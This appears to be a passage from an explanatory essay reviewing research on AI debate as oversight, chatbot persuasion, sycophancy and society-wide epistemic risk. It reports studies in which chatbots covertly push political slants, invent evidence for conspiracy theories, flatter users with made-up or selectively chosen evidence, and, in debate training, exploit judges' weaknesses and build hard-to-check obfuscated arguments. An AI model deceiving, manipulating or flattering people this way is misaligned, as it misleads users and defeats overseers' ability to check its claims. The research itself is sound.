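Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. They generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that an AI model rated most persuasive. Both people and AI models served as judges. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

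| Experiment | Judge without help | One advisor | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human advisors who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts and found that in 52% of those with a single advisor, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the advisor. An opponent would have had a reason to quote that evidence. GPT-4 misled judges much less often, and they were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer. That left an opponent little to expose, which may be why adding a second GPT-4 debater did not help.

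These experiments met all three conditions. The debaters could not fake quotations, only one of them could win, and both had read the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which his answer was correct.

### How good is the advisor?

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had AI judges answer questions from nine collections, covering subjects such as mathematics and logic. Debate gave better results on all nine than a single advisor who was wrong half the time, but the researchers note that such an advisor is easy to improve on.

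When debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, most judges did better with a debate than without help, but they did best when they could read the article themselves. When judges and debaters had the same information, debate brought little or no benefit, and the weakest judge did better alone. An opponent therefore seems to help mainly by supplying evidence the judge lacks.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the advisor argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. This is closer to ordinary life. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person using an AI system is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Judges were about as likely to agree with the advisor when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some right ones that they would otherwise have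 accepted.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead chose a subject on which people disagree strongly. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued for and against the claims and cited sources.

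Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while hearing a single advisor, randomly assigned a side, barely changed it, from 61% to 60%. People with mainstream views benefited most from having an opponent. Their accuracy rose by 7 points after a debate and fell by 7 after hearing one advisor. Sceptics improved in both cases, with no statistically clear difference between debate and a single advisor.

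In the same data, people with a single advisor ended up with the correct answer 84% of the time across the sessions in which the advisor was right, compared with 37% when the advisor was wrong. On these figures, an advisor who was right more than about 70% of the time would give better results than a debate, assuming people trusted that advisor no more than they trusted this one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone might believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, and then judge whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for them or only supported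 exploratory research.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but stayed at about 50% with a single advisor, who was again wrong half the time. The improvement after a debate is statistically clear, but the 58% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so these judges may have done little better than guessing. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which gave it more room to improve.

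Accuracy was 58% in Carro and colleagues' experiment and 88% in Khan and colleagues'. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations, and they chose judges who were often mistaken at the start. Any of these differences could explain the lower accuracy, so the gap doesn't mean that stronger debaters are worse.

Among AI judges not instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

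### When both debaters are wrong

Suppose the seller and his rival have both read a repair manual that wrongly says this model always gives off blue smoke when cold. The rival will criticise the tyres and the price but not the smoke. Colin may conclude that the smoke is harmless because even the seller's competitor didn't mention it.

The debate experiments can't show how often this happens, because the researchers always assigned one debater the correct answer. Outside an experiment, nobody knows which answer that is. Kenton and colleagues found that their debater, if given the choice, would have picked the wrong answer on 12% to 29% of questions, depending on the type of task. If two copies of the model had chosen their own sides, they might often have picked the same wrong answer.

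One remedy is to make the second debater argue against the first, whatever it believes. But an earlier paper by Carro and others reports that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, so when both debaters believe the same wrong answer, the correct answer would have the weaker advocate. Another remedy is to choose an independent opponent, such as a rival who trained with another manufacturer and might never have read the faulty manual.

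### Arguments too long to check

An opponent can point out a flaw and still fail to make the judge see it. If the seller hands Colin 40 pages on the chemistry of engine oil and the rival replies with 40 more, Colin can't tell which is right. Michael and colleagues accept that some questions may lead to such a stalemate. They hope judges will at least remain uncertain, but their own judges tended to be overconfident when nearly sure.

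Irving's proposal deals with this by narrowing the dispute until the judge has to settle only a small part of it. Suppose the seller's argument has 1,000 steps and the rival thinks one of them is false. The rival says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds a single step remains. If that step is whether the garage's invoice lists piston rings, Colin can check it even if he couldn't have followed the whole argument.

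An informed opponent protects the listener only if the opponent can find the false step in an argument. A dishonest debater may be able to build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't locate the error. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues mention a solution proposed in 2025, "prover–estimator debate". One system breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the opponent doesn't have to identify one decisive mistake. The proposal is theoretical, so how well it would work with human judges is unknown.

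Some failures of this kind are simpler. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the wrong verdicts. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Requiring at least one reply would prevent the second mistake.

### A more skilful liar

Khan and colleagues compared debaters of different strengths to test whether an opponent helps the judge or only adds another persuasive speaker, who may also be better at lying. Judges became less accurate as single advisors became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect.

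However, these comparisons measured judge accuracy in debates between equally strong opponents. Both teams rated debaters on the Elo scale, as in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Suppose that defending the truth is worth 100 points. An honest debater would then win 64% of debates against an equally skilled liar but only 36% against a liar who was 200 points stronger, so a judge who heard the stronger liar would be less accurate than a coin toss.

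To keep either debater from having more skill, researchers usually have two copies of the same AI system debate each other. Even then, there may be dishonest strategies that nobody has tried. Michael and colleagues suggest that their human debaters may have missed some, and Khan and colleagues warn that training had inclined their models to be honest. Systems that train by debating would have more opportunity to discover such strategies. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which this kind of training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They cite another in which it made a model less likely to score well by exploiting flaws in how its trainers measured success.

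Using several judges may also help, provided they don't share the same weaknesses. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of groups of people, giving more weight to confident verdicts, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer made almost no difference. Discussion helped panels of seven AI judges that mixed different models, but not panels of copies of one model.

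### When one side has no case

Suppose nearly all mechanics agree that blue smoke means burning oil, but a radio programme invites one who agrees and one who doesn't. The producer could have found a dissenter whether half of all mechanics disagreed or only one in 1,000, so his presence is almost no evidence of how many do. A listener who doesn't know this may conclude that mechanics are divided. Pairing guests in this way is called false balance, and it does the most harm to listeners who were right to begin with.

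Debates misled some listeners in the experiments. In Rahman and colleagues' study, about 13% of initially correct answers from people with mainstream views became wrong after a debate, compared with 36% after advice from a single advisor. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of claims before reading the debates and 79% afterwards, though this drop could be due to chance.

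How much a debate should change someone's mind depends on how good their reasons were beforehand. Suppose a listener is 95% sure of an answer and a debate makes the other side look right. If debates favour the correct side 70% of the time, this result has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 against the listener's answer, and their confidence should drop only to 89%. A listener who knows nothing and starts at 50% should accept the side the debate favours. But people who know little about a subject may be the least able to tell whether their confidence is justified.

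A presenter can reduce false balance by telling listeners how many mechanics hold each view and whether those mechanics reached it independently. The presenter can also ask both guests for evidence that listeners can check, since a guest whose claim is unsupported will have little to offer.

Another remedy is to let the debaters agree. Kenton and colleagues suggest an experiment in which both could choose the same answer. Carro and colleagues had to prevent this by telling their debaters to stick to their assigned positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have converged. If the seller's own mechanic and the rival's both told Colin that the engine burned oil, he would learn more from that than from an argument between them. But if they agreed that the smoke was harmless, he would still have to find out whether they had relied on the same manual, since both could then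 be repeating its mistake.

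## What changes when the speaker is an AI system?

Colin could describe the smoke to a chatbot instead of listening to two sellers. The chatbot has no car to sell and will probably give him a better answer than either man would. But he can't see what instructions it is following, and he still has to decide how far to believe it on a subject he knows little about. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. A chatbot can make more claims in a minute than a person can check in an hour, and it can adapt them to what that person already believes. If it tends to agree with its users, its agreement isn't independent evidence that they are right.

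### Asking about what you don't know

Suppose a woman knows 80 of 100 subjects well enough to notice a false answer. She asks a chatbot one question about each of 14 subjects, four from those 80 and ten from the other 20. Although she knows most subjects well, she can't judge 10 of the 14 answers (71%), because she asks mostly about subjects where she needs help.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, deliberately put people in this position by having 299 Americans discuss obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage and the Lacey Act of 1900, with GPT-3.5. About half the participants were Democrats and half Republicans. Some talked to a version with hidden instructions to take a liberal or a conservative line, and others to a neutral version. In 81% of cases, the participant's first question was what the topic was.

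The experiment compared how Democrats and Republicans responded to the liberal and conservative versions of the chatbot with how they responded to the neutral one, on topics that liberals or conservatives usually support. In five of the eight comparisons, opinions moved clearly further towards the hidden slant. Participants also divided a city's budget between four services and discussed their choices with the chatbot. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety by an average of 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. The slanted versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as safety or equality.

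The results did not change when Fisher and colleagues looked only at participants who had no prior knowledge of the topics. We can't conclude from this whether knowledge protects people, because the researchers had picked topics that few people know well. Knowing about AI may have made people slightly harder to influence. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on the conservative topics, but elsewhere the evidence was borderline or absent.

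Just over half of the participants who got a slanted version noticed the slant, but they seem to have been influenced about as much as those who didn't. The sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. It would also make sense if there were no difference, because someone who notices that an answer is slanted still doesn't know what a fair answer would have contained.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

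*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested which features of a chatbot matter most. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much various changes added to the shift in attitudes.

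| Change | Added shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict what persuades (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
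| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Personal information made little difference to persuasion, even when the model had the participant's age, party and reasons for their initial opinion. But a chatbot can adapt to a user without this information, because it can respond to each objection. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Some of that advantage may come from answering objections and some from giving people more to read, but the experiment didn't separate the two.

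The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Methods that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The researchers' automated fact-checker, which mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Attitudes would shift by 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4. The model would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with six claims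 and 16% in an average conversation. A listener would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive. A model pushed to produce more evidence apparently starts to produce bad evidence too. Participants could have reached a reasonable opinion of the policy partly for false reasons, and left with several false beliefs about the facts.

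### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people likely to be good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI system. Some of the human persuaders were members of the public selected through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

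| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in attitude, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The coaching made them use more facts, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

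In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

The AI systems changed attitudes more than the coached debaters did, but they lost this lead when the researchers limited them to replies of roughly human length and speed. Without the limits, their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. This fits the idea that the volume of information matters most, but the limits changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, so the experiment can't show which of them made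 the difference.

The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is some evidence that knowledge helps a listener resist a large number of claims, but it is indirect because the comparison is with human persuaders and better-informed people differ in other ways too.

### More claims than anyone can check

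Looking up all 37 claims at two minutes each would take a listener 74 minutes, for a conversation that typically lasted 14. Participants also couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones without checking. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly the listener felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims contributed about equally to persuasion and to the feeling of having learned a lot. Readers had the same difficulty with the deceptive written explanations described earlier, which were only a sentence or two long.

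A listener with little time can still check a few claims at random. If 11 of the 37 claims are false, three random checks have a 67% chance of finding at least one, which would be a good reason to distrust the others. If only two are false, the chance falls to 16%. Spot checks can expose a careless source with fairly little effort, but they are unlikely to find the one false claim in an otherwise accurate answer, and they don't detect misleading omissions.

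### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

An AI system that can present a lot of evidence can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They followed up with participants two months later.

Well-known conspiracy theories have long-standing rebuttals, so it was less clear whether the method would work on new ones. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments, one with 472 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and one with 1,042 in the days after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants already suspected a conspiracy. Those who discussed it with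 a model instructed to change their minds believed it less afterwards than control participants, who had either talked to a model about something else or read a fact sheet. Some analyses found that they also believed other conspiracy theories less one to two months later, but others did not.

The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

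| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Unless its instructions required accuracy, GPT-4o raised people's belief in false theories when told to argue for them about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against them. Someone convinced by such a chatbot has learned which side it was told to argue, which is no evidence about which side is right. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

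Telling the model to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by more than half and barely affected its power to refute them. Part of the drop came from the 15% of these conversations in which it did not argue for the theory at all. When it did, it could still mislead people with true statements. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where a fact-checker would find little to object to, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

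GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief in them fell by 14 points even when the model was told to increase it. This protects people who use GPT-5.2, but not those who use a model with weaker safeguards.

Corrections worked well. After the experiments, participants learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims the person had just read. Outside an experiment, people would first have to find out that they had been misled.

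Costello and colleagues did not test whether people who knew more about a theory's subject were harder to mislead. More educated participants were slightly harder to persuade, and frequent AI users somewhat harder still, while people who trusted AI were easier to persuade whether the model argued for or against a theory. The results conflict on whether a chatbot gains more trust by deceiving people. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose more after the model argued for a conspiracy theory than after it argued against one. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, trust was slightly higher after it argued against one.

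People were also more careful about what they would repeat. In the last experiment, they wrote social media posts about the theory and said how likely they were to share them. Conversations arguing against a theory reduced the proportion of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, whereas conversations arguing for it raised that proportion by at most 9.

### Agreement that is only an echo

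A chatbot can mislead someone even if nobody has told it to persuade. Models tend to agree with what the user seems to believe, a tendency researchers call "sycophancy." It arises partly because developers train models on users' ratings, and users give higher ratings to answers they like.

Suppose a chatbot answers neutral questions about engine smoke correctly nine times out of ten. If Colin asks "What causes this smoke?" and the chatbot says condensation, the likelihood ratio is 9 and he should go from 50% to 90% sure. But he has just spoken to the seller, so he types "It's only condensation, isn't it?" If the chatbot simply agrees with such suggestions 60% of the time and otherwise answers as it would a neutral question, the probability that it agrees is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 if the smoke is condensation and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 if it isn't. When it agrees, the likelihood ratio is only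 1.5, and Colin should be 60% sure.

If Colin doesn't know about the chatbot's habit, he will be 90% sure and believe that two sources agree, when the chatbot has mostly repeated the seller's story, which he passed on to it. He can avoid this by leaving the story out of his question. But if the chatbot disagrees with him, he should take that as seriously as ever. It would disagree 36% of the time if he were wrong and 4% if he were right, which is again a likelihood ratio of 9.

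A chatbot can echo a user by giving examples as well as by agreeing. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who tells a chatbot her theory and gets back examples that the theory would predict. She takes them for a fair sample of the world and becomes more confident. Suppose there are 1,000 such users, 100 of whom start with the right theory. On average, 100 will still hold it after the conversation, because each user's examples came from her own theory. But most of the 1,000 will be more confident than before.

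To test this, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The first set was 2, 4, 6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. People often guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. After each guess, GPT-5.1 supplied another set, and the researchers varied how it chose the sets.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
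|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No special instructions, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

Without special instructions, the chatbot was no more helpful than one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. The difference from random examples is large and clear, but the difference between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance. The task also lasted only three rounds, and people had nowhere else to look for information about the puzzle's hidden rule.

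People may also be reluctant to give up a chatbot that agrees with them. Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme and more confident opinions. Even so, participants rated the agreeable answers as better and were more eager to use such a chatbot again.

### Can an ideal reasoner be fooled?

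News reports describe people who became convinced of bizarre ideas during long conversations with chatbots. One was Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to test whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

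The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a true claim. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the truth. In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one piece at random. In a sycophantic reply, it supports the opinion she has just stated, making up evidence if necessary. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule and is more likely to state the view she now favours, so early agreement with a view can make later agreement with it more likely. She assumes every reply is impartial, so she gives each one a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Twelve replies in a row supporting the false view would take her from 50% to more than 99% sure of it.

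The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy. With a chatbot that always agreed, half the users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at some point. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became that sure more often than with an impartial chatbot.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it. If the user states the false view, an impartial chatbot will report a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports that view, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. The user therefore drifts towards the false view even though everything the chatbot says is true.

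Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimates how often from its replies. This user was misled much less often. When the chatbot was sycophantic at least 60% of the time, she noticed quickly and stopped relying on it. At rates from 10% to 50%, she was still misled more often than by an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that could state only true facts misled her more often than one that could invent them, probably because selective use of facts is harder to spot than invention.

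This last result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. Because the informed user has an accurate model of the chatbot and updates by Bayes' rule, she is right 99% of the time when she is 99% sure of something. The claim was initially as likely to be true as false, so she can become 99% sure of the falsehood in only about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy she considers possible. The large effects all depend on the user not suspecting the chatbot.

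None of this is evidence about how often real people are misled. The simulated user talks to nobody else for 100 rounds, whereas Colin can ring a garage. Chandra and colleagues cite research that puts the rate of sycophancy at 50% to 70% across several leading models. But Batista and Griffiths report that models in that research abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

### Belief offloading

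People have long stored phone numbers in their phones instead of remembering them. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that people can hand over the forming of beliefs in a similar way. They count a belief as "offloaded" onto an AI system if it meets three conditions:

1. The person holds the belief because of what the system said, and did not merely look up something they already accepted.
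2. The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. The belief lasts and continues to guide what the person does in other situations.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy food, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer's own values would have led them to the cheaper Aldi, but they keep shopping at Waitrose and gradually come to identify with its customers.

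This argument is about what could happen, and its example is imaginary. Its conditions would also cover much ordinary learning. Ruth believes that blue smoke means burning oil because a teacher told her. She acts on this belief and has held it for years. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system generates or frames a belief in a way the person would not have come up with alone, but teachers do that too. A person's vulnerability depends on whether they have other beliefs that would expose an error. Ruth has since seen many engines, and the newcomer could check prices in another shop.

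The persuasion experiments test parts of this idea. The donations show that people will act on what a chatbot tells them, at least when doing so costs them less than £1. The changes in attitude mostly didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation.

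### Paid conversations and ordinary use

Nearly everyone in these experiments was taking part in a paid survey, often on a topic the researchers had chosen. Being paid gave them a reason to read long replies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, people could leave after two exchanges without losing pay and still averaged seven, so they were evidently interested. But they had already agreed to spend time on a survey, and people who would never choose to discuss housing policy with a chatbot may respond differently. For these reasons, the experiments probably overstate how much one conversation affects an average person.

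The experiments may also understate some of the ways people are vulnerable. A regular user talks to the same chatbot hundreds of times and may come to trust it, while most of these participants had only one or a few conversations with an unfamiliar one. Nobody debriefs a regular user afterwards. Telling people they are dealing with AI may not help much, since research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

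The biggest difference is that most of the persuasive models had instructions to change people's minds, which ordinary chatbots usually lack. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who researched political topics with chatbots that had no such instructions became better informed. The results for covertly slanted or deceptive models apply to ordinary users only if someone gives their chatbot similar instructions, or if its training has a similar effect.

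Colin asks one question, reads one answer and decides that afternoon whether to buy the car, which is very different from a 14-minute debate about policy. If the answer is wrong, it won't help him that its effect on his beliefs would fade within a year, because he will already have decided.

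## What happens when one system informs very many people?

If a chatbot misleads only Colin about the smoke, at most one buyer gets a bad car, and his neighbour may still correct him. The neighbour is less likely to do so if the chatbot tells everyone the same thing, because he will have heard it too.

Suppose 1,001 people answer a series of yes-or-no questions about cars. Each of them is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On a typical question about 600 people give the right answer, and the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in ten billion, so anyone who took a poll would know the answer. Now suppose they all ask the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, and believe it. Each person is now right much more often, but on one question in ten everyone is wrong together, and a poll wouldn't reveal the mistake because everyone would give the same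 answer.

For a private decision such as buying a car, the chatbot is the better choice because it reduces the average number of people with a wrong answer from 400 to 100. Even if the harm grew with the square of the number of people who were wrong at once, the chatbot would cause less harm on average, about 100,000 units compared with 160,000. The case against relying on it therefore has to be based on decisions that people make together, such as votes, or on mistakes that they would have corrected by comparing answers.

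The group loses its protection long before everyone uses the chatbot. If the chatbot is wrong and 100 of the 1,001 people follow it, the majority is still right 99.7% of the time. If 167 people follow it, or one in six, the majority is about as likely to be wrong as right. If 250 follow it, the majority will almost certainly be wrong.

### From too many sources to too few

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, studied the problem at the scale of a country. They defined an epistemically secure society as one that reliably averts threats to how it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. They ran workshops on invented but plausible crises and asked what would stop a democracy from responding in time.

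Most of the threats Seger and colleagues identified come from an excess of sources. Adversaries and "blunderers" can easily spread falsehoods, people have too little attention for everything they receive, and insular groups reject whatever challenges their views. Seger's group also warned against fixing such threats one at a time, because a remedy for one can make another worse. A single trusted AI system might be such a remedy. It would save people's attention and filter out many blunderers, but everyone would then depend on it.

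The papers of 2026 pay more attention to that dependence. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026), whose 30 authors include Seger, describes three ways in which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. AI can persuade and manipulate people, and it can take over thinking they used to do themselves. People and AI systems can also learn from each other's output until both draw on a narrower range of ideas. According to the paper, this last process is already making ideas more alike.

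Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) look further ahead in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which builds such systems. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals, such as acquiring knowledge, without sustained human input, and that shapes what people can know. For example, an agent in charge of an archive might reorganise it so that some records became hard to find. A historian who trusted the catalogue would then be misled, even though nobody had lied.

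Much of this is a forecast, but Marchal and colleagues say that millions of people already turn to AI systems to help them understand the world. They also cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles. At this scale, even rare errors reach many people. If 100 million people each asked one question a day and 1% of the answers were wrong, they would get a million wrong answers a day.

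### Measuring dependence in a network

Sullivan, Sondag and colleagues, in *Vulnerability in Social Epistemic Networks* (2020), imagine a woman called Eva who gets her information from Steve, Theresa, Ursula and Vera. When Steve disagrees with the other three, she sides with the majority. Then she overhears the three women talking to a man called Luke, and realises that much of what they tell her comes from him. She has two sources rather than four, and has been counting Luke's view three times against Steve's once.

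To measure this, Sullivan and colleagues give each person in a network a score. Roughly, it is the product of three numbers:

- how many sources the person has that are independent of one another, up to five;
- how independent those sources are, measured by the number of steps of testimony that connect them, again up to five;
- how many different viewpoints the person's sources express.

Suppose Eva's sources all share one viewpoint. With four unconnected sources, she scores 4 × 5 × 1 = 20. Once Luke informs three of them, only Steve and one of the women are unconnected, so her score falls to 2 × 5 × 1 = 10.

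Vulnerability, in their sense, is how far a person's score could fall if a few links appeared or disappeared anywhere in the network. Three new links from Luke halved Eva's score, even though she was still talking to the same four people. A popular chatbot could play Luke's role for a whole town, and Eva is unlikely to overhear other people's conversations with it.

Sullivan and colleagues applied the score to a week of tweets about vaccine safety in March 2017. From 36,390 users, they extracted a core of 185 accounts that repeatedly shared one another's posts. Only 28 of these (15%) reached 18 points, the researchers' threshold for a good position. Another 64 scored zero, which means they had fewer than two independent sources within the core.

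Those figures probably make the users look worse informed than they were. People retweet what they agree with, so the data leave out posts they read and rejected, and also everything they learned outside Twitter. The score also doesn't measure whether a source is reliable. Someone who followed three unconnected experts who all supported vaccination would score 3 × 5 × 1 = 15 and fall short, while someone with three less independent sources, one of whom opposed vaccination, could score 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

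### A propagandist who never lies

In December 1953, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use their own science to counter the evidence that smoking causes cancer. The next year, their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized studies favorable to the industry. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a model to test whether such a campaign could work without any false results.

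1. An old treatment succeeds half the time. A new one succeeds 55% of the time, but scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%.
2. In each round, every scientist who thinks the new treatment is probably better tries it on, say, ten patients. The scientists share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
3. Policy makers run no trials. They begin by doubting the new treatment and update on the results of the scientists they listen to.
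4. A propagandist sees every result and sends the policy makers only those in which the new treatment succeeded less than half the time.

In many of the simulations the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood.

Suppose 20 scientists are testing the new treatment. An average result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 1.22, so a policy maker who listens to ten of them should multiply the odds by about 7 in a typical round. But chance alone will produce fewer than five successes in 26% of the trials, so the propagandist has about five discouraging results to pass on, which together divide the odds by about 24. The policy maker's odds therefore fall by roughly 70% in each round. The policy maker would have to listen to 16 of the 20 scientists for the two influences to cancel out.

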